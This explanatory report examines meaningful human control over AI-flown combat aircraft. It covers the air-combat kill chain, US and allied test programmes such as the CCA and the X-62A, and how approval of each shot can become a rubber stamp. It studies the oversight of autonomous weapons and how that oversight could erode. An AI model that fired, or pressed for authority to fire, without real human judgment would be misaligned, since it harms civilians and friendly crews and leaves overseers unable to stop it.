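# Meaningful human control over lethal decisions by AI fighter aircraft

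## How an air engagement works and where a human decision can enter

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding, authority and ability to intervene to be responsible for a use of force. The phrase comes from broader debates about autonomous weapons, but the requirement matters particularly for fighters, which are built to destroy other aircraft. AI software now flies some combat aircraft, and air forces say that a person will still decide when these aircraft use lethal force.

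The meaning of that promise depends on which decisions there are to make. Shooting down an aircraft takes a series of smaller decisions, which several people share and software already helps with. American forces call this series a kill chain. *Scale Scope Speed Survivability* (2023), a Mitchell Institute policy paper on air power, divides it into six steps: find, fix (establish where the object is), track, target, engage and assess. Much of the American procedure for these steps is public, including who decides what.

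### From a radar return to a target

Most pilots in a modern engagement first detect their opponent on radar. They also hear about it from a controller, who watches a wider area from a ground station, ship or radar aircraft and talks to the fighters by radio and data link. Under ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), the US services' shared manual for these exchanges, controllers sort traffic into "groups" of aircraft within three nautical miles of each other and give each group's position, altitude, direction and identity. Software does much of the finding and tracking. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes military software that fuses sensor feeds into a common picture. People choose where to look and which tracks matter, and they can freely change those choices.

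The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), its doctrine for fighting other air forces, distinguishes three levels of identification: whether an object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of aircraft it is, and what it intends to do. The doctrine prefers electronic methods to visual identification because they are faster and more reliable. One such method is to interrogate the aircraft's transponder, a radio device that answers with a code. None of these methods directly shows intent, so someone has to infer it from what the aircraft is doing.

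Radio vocabulary distinguishes an aircraft's identity from permission to attack it. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a "bogey" is a contact whose identity is unknown. A "bandit" is a positively identified enemy, but the term does not authorize an attack. Only "hostile" means an enemy that the crew may fire on under the rules in force. The codebook warns against confusing this use of "hostile" with the same word on a tactical data link. Pilots learn the difference in training, but developers have to build it into software that takes identities from the data link.

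The next step is the decision to intercept, which pilots call the commit. The combatant commander, who is in charge of US forces in a region, holds the authority to commit and can delegate it to a mission commander, a flight leader or a controller. Anyone else may only recommend a commit. Planners set the criteria before take-off, such as a distance from a defended place or a list of aircraft types. A computer could check most such criteria, and if it did, the human decision would be the one the planners made hours earlier. The commit is reversible because the fighters can still turn round.

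A pilot who then calls "targeted" takes responsibility for a particular group. The controller listens and corrects mistakes, so a second person checks the choice of target before anyone fires. In one of ALSSA's examples, a pilot claims the south group and the controller replies that the pilot has actually targeted the south middle group. Software can also choose the target. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a research simulator in which the program picks an eligible target whenever an aircraft requests a shot.

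### Firing, and the point of no return

Permission to fire can come from outside the cockpit or from the pilot's own reading of the rules. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a ground control centre may be the lowest level with authority to engage when identification is difficult. Under ALSSA's procedures, in other cases, a fighter crew that judges a group hostile may shoot once it has met the rules of engagement.

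The crew also has to judge whether the missile will hit the target. That depends on range, height, speed and what the target does next, and software is good at calculating the odds. *PoKER* (2026), for example, is a machine-learning model that estimates an air-to-air missile's probability of kill against targets whose behaviour is partly random. A pilot can use such an estimate to judge whether a shot is likely to work, but not whether the target is the right one.

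The crew can call off the attack until the weapon leaves the aircraft. In the U.S. Marine Corps codebook, "abort" applies only before release. "Cease fire" stops further shots, but missiles in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and destroy the missiles in flight, which can work only if the missiles can be destroyed on command.

How much control a pilot keeps after launch depends on the missile. A semi-active radar missile homes on reflections from the launching aircraft's radar, so a pilot who turns the radar away will usually spoil the attack. A heat-seeking missile does not need the aircraft's radar. The AIM-120, an American active-radar missile, falls in between. According to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, on a long shot it flies on inertial guidance while the launching aircraft sends it updates on the target, then switches to its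 own radar for the last part. Cutting off the updates makes a miss more likely, but the missile keeps flying and may still turn on its radar and find something to hit. In one of Sun and Tan's simulations, a missile fired from about 30 kilometres away took 28 or 36 seconds to arrive, depending on the guidance method. They present this case as a check on the simulator, not as data about a real weapon.

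The last step is to assess whether the shot worked. Crews call "splash" when they see a hit that had the desired effect, and "faded" when their sensors lose the group. At long range they may only be able to call "faded", which could mean that the aircraft was destroyed or that it dived out of sight. Software can report that the track has gone. Somebody then decides whether to fire again, which is a new use of force with its own point of no return.

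### Close combat

If the two sides keep closing, they reach the "merge", where the aircraft can see each other. ALSSA gives radio priority to the controller before the commit and just after it, to the fighters once targeting begins, and at the merge to the pilot who is fighting, with the controller last. *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a US Navy training text, tells pilots to take advantage of seeing the opponent first and to shoot immediately if they have a shot. The weapons are short-range missiles and the gun, whose shells cannot be recalled once fired.

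At close range, a pilot gains a view of the other aircraft, but people outside the fight lose theirs. When friendly and other aircraft are within five nautical miles of each other, a controller may answer a request for identification with "furball". So for everyone except the pilot, the human decision that governs a close fight is largely the earlier decision to enter it. If software is flying the aircraft, that may be true for everyone. Whether a remote supervisor could keep up depends on timing, which has to be calculated separately.

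### Rules of engagement and the law of war

The meaning of "hostile" depends on the rules of engagement, which are orders from a military authority that define when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. These rules reflect political as well as legal decisions and can forbid attacks that the law would allow. For instance, a government that wants to avoid a wider war may let its pilots fire only in self-defence.

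Requiring more approvals does not always improve decisions. U.S. Air Force doctrine warns that very restrictive rules teach crews to wait for someone senior. It reprints Benjamin Lambeth's account of the air war in Afghanistan, where an overloaded approval process lengthened the kill chain and some fast-moving targets escaped. An air force has an obvious interest in this argument, but anyone who proposes adding a human decision still has to explain what that person will know that the crew does not.

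The law of war underlies the rules of engagement and binds attackers regardless of their orders. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three duties that are relevant here. The United States has not ratified this treaty but accepts the duties in substance.

Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at military objectives. An enemy fighter is a military objective and an airliner in ordinary service is not, so in air combat compliance depends mostly on the identification step. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This question may hardly arise over open sea. Over a city, falling wreckage could kill people on the ground, and sensors cannot measure how many civilian deaths a military advantage would justify.

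The principle of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If nobody can redirect or destroy a missile after launch, attackers can no longer stop the attack, so they must take all precautions before firing.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually classify them by the human operator's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the three common categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the weapon and can halt an attack. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.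 US policy defines these categories in roughly the same way. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" because a person chose the target, even though no one may be able to stop the missile after launch.

These labels describe a person's position in the decision process, but not how well the person decides. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea misidentified two American F/A-18F fighters and fired missiles at them, hitting one. The captain was fully in the loop, yet the Navy's investigation found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many other contributing causes, some of them systemic. Fighter pilots can apparently make the same kind of mistake. In March 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18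 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed responsible for the loss of American F-15Es, an incident then still under investigation.

The Gettysburg case also had someone in the position of a human on the loop, although the weapon was not autonomous. A battle watch captain was following events and could have ordered a halt. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that this officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. During that time, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

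Describing a human as "out of the loop" can also understate that person's control. Suppose a commander activates an autonomous weapon for ten minutes over a stretch of sea, after studying how the weapon behaves and confirming that no friendly or civilian aircraft will be there. Nobody approves the individual shots, yet the commander may understand the likely consequences better than the Gettysburg's captain did. The same label would apply if the commander activated the weapon under a busy air route. The example is hypothetical partly because such weapons are still rare. CSIS says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, though the same paper elsewhere describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

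### How combat software learns

Newer air-combat software learns its tactics through reinforcement learning rather than following moves written out by programmers. The software acts in a great many simulated fights and receives numerical scores called rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less.

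In the standard scenarios of Sun and Tan's simulator, the policy receives a table every 0.4 seconds with 40 numbers for each aircraft or missile. It then picks one of 15 settings for heading, one of 15 for altitude and one of 9 for speed, and whether to fire. The table includes which side each aircraft is on, so the policy does not have to identify it, and the standard set of actions has no option to ask permission. This is a reasonable simplification for a research tool, but it leaves two of the steps where people decide most today out of the task that the software learns.

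The reward is an evaluation function, a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score. In this simulator it is a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with terms such as geometry, altitude, missile launches and their outcomes, survival and victory. Researchers choose the weights, and a weight of zero switches a term off. Training uses the reward to shape what the software does, but an evaluation function can also be used only to measure performance. Sun and Tan trained a policy on the F-16 alone, then measured its win rate in four other aircraft, which averaged 45.5% after they adapted the flight controllers. A test can also count shots at the wrong aircraft or disobeyed orders to stop, even if the reward had no term for either. But testing does not remove these failures, and a policy trained without those terms had no direct incentive to avoid them.

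## What AI combat aircraft do today and what their crews decide

A policy in Sun and Tan's simulator can fire without human approval, but the US Air Force says its first uncrewed fighters will not. These aircraft belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which aims to give the pilots of crewed fighters a few jet-powered drones to fly with. The two designs are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. Prototypes have a Y prefix, as in YFQ-44A. Each design fired its first missile in 2026, at a virtual target.

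### Aircraft and software under separate contracts

The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026. It wants more than 150 combat-capable CCA by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reported a plan to buy at least 500 by 2032. These numbers matter for human control because the Air Force intends each operator to manage several aircraft, as Lt. Col. Matthew Borger, who works on the programme at its combat command, told an industry forum (Aerospace America, 2026).

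Each CCA needs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy makes the aircraft take off, follow a route and land. Mission autonomy decides tactics and tasks, and the Air Force buys it separately from the aircraft. Six companies can sell mission autonomy to the programme over six years. Three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have funding for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. All six must follow a government-owned standard that lets any company's software run on either aircraft.

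Anduril has already tried such a swap in the air. Its engineer Tyler Gavin told the forum that in February, Shield AI's program, Hivemind, ran a series of mission tests on a Fury, and that Anduril's own software then took over mid-flight and repeated them.

The Air Force has not yet decided which software will choose tactics in its first operational Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and it could replace that software later. The 2026 tests are evidence of how people directed particular prototypes running particular programs. A promise of human control must also cover any software that replaces those programs.

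The contracts also give the suppliers a financial incentive, but it is unclear whether it favours human control. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets its users' needs, judged partly on operators' feedback and performance in combat. It did not list obedience to orders as a measure. Operators would presumably complain about software that ignored their orders, but they might also complain if it kept asking for permission.

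On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight. Nobody was hurt, and flights resumed in May. An operator who gives the right order still depends on the flight software to carry it out, though the accident provides little evidence about whether mission software follows orders.

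### Giving tasks instead of flying

Operators direct a CCA mostly through what Borger called "intent-based commands". The operator might name a task, and the software works out the route, speed and position. Gavin said that Anduril chose not to give the Fury's operator a stick and throttle. An operator who dislikes what the aircraft is doing would therefore have to give it a different command, which the software would also have to interpret.

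Anduril's YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously on its first flight, while General Atomics began with a ground control station to reduce risk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*.

Suppliers describe the abilities of their mission software in broad terms. Shield AI says that Hivemind lets aircraft avoid no-fly zones and respond to unexpected conditions "without human intervention". According to FlightGlobal (2026), Hivemind will handle the YFQ-44A's tactical work, including targeting and the use of air-to-air weapons. These are intended functions, and the first flights tested much less. In February 2026 Collins's program, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*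 (2026) quotes General Atomics as saying that the aircraft carried out the commands "with high accuracy", but gives no figure. A Collins manager told FlightGlobal that month that the work was still focused on "aviating and navigating", with tactical uses to follow.

In combat the operator may be a fighter pilot who is already busy. On 17 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to control an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stood in for a CCA. The companies paid for the demonstration themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit*. Seck (2026), in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, reported a similar flight, announced in May 2026, that paired an F-35 with an MQ-20 over a satellite data link. Both flights showed that a pilot can send instructions to a drone from a fighter, but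 neither was a test of judging targets under fire.

The Air Force has started to study the pilot's workload. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58s, smaller uncrewed jets that also stand in for CCA, in a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range. Maj. Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who helps run the tests, said the main aim was to see how well a person could manage both a fighter and several autonomous aircraft. The team recommended how cockpit displays should show what the software is doing and what it will do next. Aerospace America gives no measurements of workload, so it is hard to tell how close the pilots came to their limits.

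Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, said that pilots at first wanted every piece of information and control over every detail. As they grew more comfortable, their attitude became "Nah, I don't need to see that." This may well be sensible, since a pilot cannot fly a fighter and also watch every heading change of two drones. But a pilot could feel comfortable without information that would have changed a decision to shoot.

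### Who approves a shot

Borger gave the clearest official account of how software and operators should divide the work. The software can help identify threats and recommend attacks, while operators "validate hostile status and authorize weapons release", in Aerospace America's words. A person therefore still makes two of the most important decisions in an engagement. Borger presented this as a requirement of Pentagon policy, but that policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

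McMullen's team at Eglin has built a version of this rule into its experiments. The software must request permission before each simulated shot, even when it learned its tactics through reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a promise, because the testers had to make the request work in flight. But a pilot could satisfy the rule by approving every request within a second, and the evidence does not include figures for how often pilots refused, how long they took, or how often they approved a shot at the wrong aircraft.

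Missile testing on the YFQ-44A began in February 2026, when the aircraft started to carry dummy versions of the radar-guided AIM-120 missile so that engineers could check how it handled. The next tests checked the link between aircraft and weapon and whether the aircraft followed operators' commands precisely in a simulated environment. The Air Force did not say whether those commands included an order to abort.

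The first live shot followed in July, when a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give more details (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026).

Mark Shushnar, who runs Anduril's aircraft business, said that the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". He did not name the operator, say what the operator could see, or mention a second approval between the order and the launch. By his account, a person ordered the attack, apparently with one instruction that both assigned the target and gave permission to fire.

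The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* contains two statements that are hard to reconcile. It says that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. But it also quotes Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying that the tests show CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

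The statements are compatible if a person picks the target and orders the attack, and the software then flies into position, works out the timing and releases the missile. Shushnar's account fits this reading. But whether a person picks the target depends on what a pilot is allowed to put into the parameters. If the order is to attack one track that the pilot has already declared hostile, a person has made the important decision, and the weapon would count as semi-autonomous under US policy. If the order is to attack anything hostile inside a certain area for the next ten minutes, the pilot has still defined the parameters, but the software would choose the targets, and the weapon would count as autonomous under the same policy. The Air Force's first statement seems to rule out this second kind of order, but White's does not.

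Even the narrower order leaves a gap between the decision and the launch. The aircraft may need time to get into range, and meanwhile the track may turn out to be an airliner. The operator's approval then gives meaningful control only if the operator learns this and can still cancel the launch. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force said how long the gap lasted in July or whether anyone practised cancelling.

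Officials have also described the promise with different time limits. In February, they said that people would keep the authority to release weapons "through the developmental testing process", according to a paraphrase in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. In July, the Air Force called human oversight "a foundational principle" of the programme and gave no end date. A reporter's paraphrase is limited evidence of what officials meant. But a promise that covered only testing would be weak, because nobody shoots back at the test range and the Air Force gives up little there by waiting for a person to decide.

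The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November, also an AIM-120 at a digital target. The test took place over the China Lake range in California, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). The Air Force said earlier flights with inert missiles had again checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Rogoway does not identify who approved the shot. The general rule implies that an operator did, but the public evidence is weaker than for the YFQ-44A, whose maker at least described the order.

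Both shots tested a chain of equipment more than anyone's judgment. The operator knew in advance that there would be a target and that the purpose of the flight was to fire at it, and there was no risk that a digital target would turn out to be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. More demanding trials may follow. DefenseScoop's *General Atomics*, a page of news on the company, lists CCA participation in an exercise called Emerald Flag, planned for December 2026.

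### AI pilots with people aboard: the X-62A

The best-known AI-flown fighter, the X-62A VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Safety pilots aboard can take back control. A Fury carries no crew, so its operator cannot take over in the same way.

Its dogfighting tests grew out of AlphaDogfight, a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A program from Heron Systems, a small company that Shield AI later bought, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated fights with guns. The program had exact information about its opponent's position, so the contest mostly tested manoeuvring. Nobody had to identify the other aircraft or decide whether to attack it.

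FlightGlobal reports that in 2023 Hivemind flew the X-62A in real dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about flight safety but weaker evidence about human control, because the dogfights did not test the switch in a situation where the pilots needed it.

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the aircraft. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes it manoeuvring at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet. Kendall said afterwards that the software was still learning but could be trusted to decide whether to launch weapons, and that people would always oversee the use of those weapons. One flight is weak evidence that the software can be trusted with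 that decision. But his remark suggests that the Air Force's rule against autonomous firing is partly a policy choice, and some of the people who make such choices already think the software could do more.

More recent flights have given the software harder tasks. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent on the X-62A had performed manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026). There is a good case for leaving missile evasion to software, because it must happen within seconds and does not require a decision to kill anyone.

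In April 2026, in a test programme called HAVE HEAT, an agent flew intercepts using live data from an infrared sensor under the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that the target was a T-38 training jet and that the agent was responding to a real sensor instead of simulated data. A real sensor can lose a target or mistake something else for it, a problem the program in AlphaDogfight never had.

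These intercepts tested only part of an air-to-air engagement. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* describes the software as spotting and tracking other aircraft, then moving to intercept them, all of which comes before the decision to fire. The article connects this to the air-to-air work that the Air Force wants from CCA. The testers had also arranged for the T-38 to be there, so the software did not have to work out whether it was an enemy.

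People were almost certainly aboard the X-62A for these flights. A photograph in DefenseScoop (2026) shows the Test Pilot School's research director, Rachel Kinard, and a squadron commander, Lt. Col. Philip Downing, leaving for one of them. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules and extra computing hardware meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its operators set. So the X-62A's crew decides whether the software may keep flying. The aircraft's tests have not yet provided public evidence about a person approving a real shot.

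### Centaur on the Gripen E

Sweden tried a different arrangement in 2025, in which software flew an ordinary fighter while the pilot stayed in charge of the weapons. Saab and the German military AI company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur on Saab's Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June. According to Saab, the pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred through engagements beyond visual range and then cued the pilot to fire. The opponent on the third flight was a real Gripen D. In some set-ups, the testers cut off the data the aircraft would normally get from outside commanders.

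The engagements were simulated, and the description comes from the companies that sell the products. If that description is accurate, this is the simplest form of consent in any of these programmes. The person who approves the shot sits in the aircraft and can refuse it without a data link. Jamming would not remove that ability, but it might cut off the operator of a CCA.

The pilot's presence does not guarantee an independent decision, though. Centaur chose where to shoot from and when to suggest the shot. A pilot who has not been flying may understand less about how the fight developed, and a cue to fire is hard to ignore when the opponent may be about to fire too. Saab did not report whether a pilot ever declined a cue. Pilots' responses to deliberately bad cues would have revealed more about human control than their responses to good ones.

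### Missile shots at real targets in Australia and Turkey

Australia and Turkey had already fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets at physical targets before the United States first fired one from an uncrewed jet. In December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) identifies the target as an Australian-made Phoenix.

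According to Boeing's announcement of the test, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 in flight. A crewed F/A-18F found and tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 then changed position, received authorization from the E-7A and fired.

That account is more informative than those of either American shot. According to it, the operator in the E-7A authorized the shot after the aircraft had moved into position, and so approved something close to the actual shot. Controllers already give crewed fighters permission to fire in a similar way, with a similar weakness. The operator depended on a track from another aircraft's sensors, and an error in that track could have reached everyone at once. A test against a known target drone on a range reveals little about whether anyone would notice such an error.

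In the Turkish test, which came slightly earlier, an uncrewed Kizilelma fighter launched two Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a physical target drone. Its Turkish manufacturer, Baykar, said the aircraft had found and tracked the drone with its own radar. If so, a single uncrewed aircraft carried out most of the kill chain, whereas the MQ-28 relied on a crewed fighter to find its target.

Trevithick does not say who authorized the Turkish shot. Judging by how such tests usually work, a person probably did. Baykar's drones normally have crews in ground stations, and a company testing an expensive missile has good reason to keep a person in charge of the launch. The missile's success shows that the aircraft can complete an attack, but not how a person would control one.

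### What is known about China

There is much less evidence about China. It displayed several uncrewed combat jets at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, and its air force has released footage of the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. Outside analysts often suggest that the second crew member in the two-seat J-20 would direct such drones. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since directing drones would be a lot of work for a pilot flying alone.

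In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported on published Chinese research in which a small drone flown by AI beat one flown remotely by a person on the ground. The experiment tested manoeuvring, much like AlphaDogfight, and the human pilot was at a disadvantage because they were not in the aircraft. Neither the research nor the footage provides reliable evidence about who would approve a shot from a Chinese uncrewed fighter, or whether anyone would have to.

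### Functions and roles compared

| Aircraft | What the software did or is meant to do | What the person does | Evidence for the person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQ-44A Fury (United States) | Flew the aircraft, took in a target track and fired an AIM-120 at a digital target. Targeting is an intended function of its mission software. | Orders the attack | Anduril's description of the July 2026 shot, in Breaking Defense; a general promise by the U.S. Air Force |
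| FQ-42A Vengeance (United States) | Flew for more than four hours on an operator's commands; a prototype later fired an AIM-120 at a digital target | Gives tasks and, under the programme's rule, approves weapon release | General Atomics' account of the flight, in Air & Space Forces Magazine; no description of who approved the November 2026 shot in Rogoway |
| XQ-58 (United States, test stand-in) | Flew intercepts beyond visual range and requested simulated shots | Grants or refuses permission | A test officer's statement, in Aerospace America; no figures on refusals |
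| X-62A VISTA (United States) | Flew dogfights, missile evasion and 27 intercepts guided by a live sensor | Monitors from the cockpit and can take over | DARPA's account of the 2023 dogfights; a crew photograph from 2026, in DefenseScoop |
| Gripen E with Centaur (Sweden) | Manoeuvred in simulated engagements and cued the pilot to fire | Hands over control and decides whether to follow the cue | Saab's announcement; no report of a declined cue |
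| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | Moved into position and fired an AIM-120 that destroyed a target drone | Authorizes the shot from a radar aircraft | Boeing's step-by-step announcement |
| Kizilelma (Turkey) | Tracked a target drone, according to Baykar, and fired a missile at it | Probably orders the shot from the ground | Inference from how Baykar's drones normally operate; nothing on authorization in Trevithick |
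| GJ-11 (China) | Flew in formation with a crewed fighter | Unknown | Official footage, which does not settle the question |

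## What meaningful human control and controllability mean

In the tests at Eglin, the software had to request permission before each simulated shot. Most people would probably call that human control, but whether it is *meaningful* human control is harder to say. Campaigners, philosophers and lawyers have offered different answers since 2013, and these are easier to compare when applied to the same made-up case.

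A fighter pilot is leading two drones. The software on one of them classifies a distant track as hostile, flies the drone into position and requests permission to fire a missile. The pilot's display shows the track, the word "hostile" and a button. Two seconds later the pilot presses the button, and the drone fires.

### Capacity, exercise and responsibility

People often confuse three things in a case like this: whether the system is controllable, whether the pilot actually exercises control, and who is responsible for the result. The drone is controllable because it cannot fire without a person's approval. The pilot's control depends on whether they thought about the request or just pressed the button. The question of responsibility becomes urgent if the track turns out to be an airliner.

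The battle watch captain in the Gettysburg case was able to halt the firing but did not do so in time. A pilot can also exercise control carefully and not be to blame for a terrible result, for instance if another aircraft supplied a false track and the pilot had no way of knowing it was false.

Blame can also fall on people who had very little control. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, uses the term "cooked apples" for sane and decent soldiers who lose awareness of the situation and the ability to act on it because their role in a decision system has shrunk. Devitt argues that they are not responsible for what happens, but an investigation might still find that one of them pressed the button.

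People can be responsible for results they could not control. Wood (2026) gives the example of someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where the bullets land but does control the gun, and is to blame for using it negligently.

These distinctions matter because people want human control for different reasons. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a think tank paper, identifies three worries: that software will hit the wrong target and nobody will be accountable, that machines will take over moral judgments that people ought to make, and that weapons will malfunction and do great harm before anyone can stop them. A reliable off switch would help a lot with malfunctions but much less with the other two worries.

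### Controllability in control engineering

Control engineers have an exact definition of controllability, which goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. Describe a system by a list of n numbers, x, such as its position and speed, and let u stand for the inputs, such as thrust. In the simplest case the state changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix A describes how the system changes by itself and B describes how the inputs affect it. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any chosen final state, some input takes it from one to the other in a finite time. To check this, engineers put the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when the combined matrix has rank n, which means that the inputs can push the state, directly or indirectly, in n independent directions.

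For an aircraft moving along a straight line, the state is its position and speed, so n = 2, and the input is acceleration. B = (0, 1), because acceleration changes the speed directly, and AB = (1, 0), because the speed then changes the position. These directions are independent, so the system is controllable. For any target position and speed, some schedule of speeding up and slowing down will bring the aircraft to that position at that speed.

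Whether a system is controllable depends on whose inputs go into the equation. A missile that accepts no commands after launch can still be controllable by its own guidance computer, but for the pilot who launched it, B is zero and the missile is uncontrollable.

This definition leaves out most of what a supervising pilot needs. It allows control to take any finite amount of time, but an abort order that takes ten seconds to work is useless if the missile launches in four. It also doesn't require anyone to know what state the system is in, which engineers treat as a separate property called observability. And a system can meet the definition even if its operator steers it towards the wrong target.

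The definition also demands too much in one respect. A pilot only needs to be able to get a drone reliably into a few states, such as holding fire or flying home, not into every possible state. So in debates about weapons, controllability usually has the looser meaning that authorised people can direct, limit, stop or redirect the system in time to affect what happens. NATO's "governability" is a similar idea.

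Horowitz and Scharre treat controllability as a matter of design, testing and training. They list safeguards in hardware and software, realistic tests against opponents who adapt, clear displays, procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits and protection against tampering. The list comes from US policy, whose own standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". An AI wingman could meet every item and still be poorly controlled if the pilot supervising it approved whatever appeared on the screen.

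### What the pilot has to know

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in response to the British government. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 military doctrine note described an uncrewed aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor. The note said that letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

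Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that someone will always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" in that sense rules out no autonomous weapon. The group wanted control over each individual attack and set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why a specific object "has been suggested as a target". A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

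In the wingman case, pressing the button meets the requirement for positive action. Accountability depends on military law and on what investigators can reconstruct afterwards. The display gives the pilot too little information, because it labels the aircraft "hostile" without showing the reasons for that conclusion. If it also showed that the aircraft had taken off from an enemy airfield and had just fired at a friendly one, the pilot could assess the conclusion.

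Other campaigners asked for more. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone cannot be recalled after it leaves a sling.

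They are right about full awareness, which no fighter pilot has ever had. Their reply about aborting is weaker. It rebuts a demand that people be able to recall every weapon after launch, but the wingman's pilot could reasonably insist on being able to cancel the attack up to the moment of release.

Horowitz and Scharre base their own definition on how armed forces already use weapons. It requires that people make informed, conscious decisions; that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and that designers, testers and trainers have done enough to ensure effective control. By this standard, a pilot who fires at a target beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though machines supply all the information and then guide the missile, but someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on does not.

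The pilot with the wingman could be in either position. If the pilot has followed the track for ten minutes and has already heard a controller declare it hostile, two seconds may be plenty. If the pilot has been dodging a missile and first sees the track when the request appears, the request is not much better than the light bulb. Timing the button presses alone would not distinguish these two cases.

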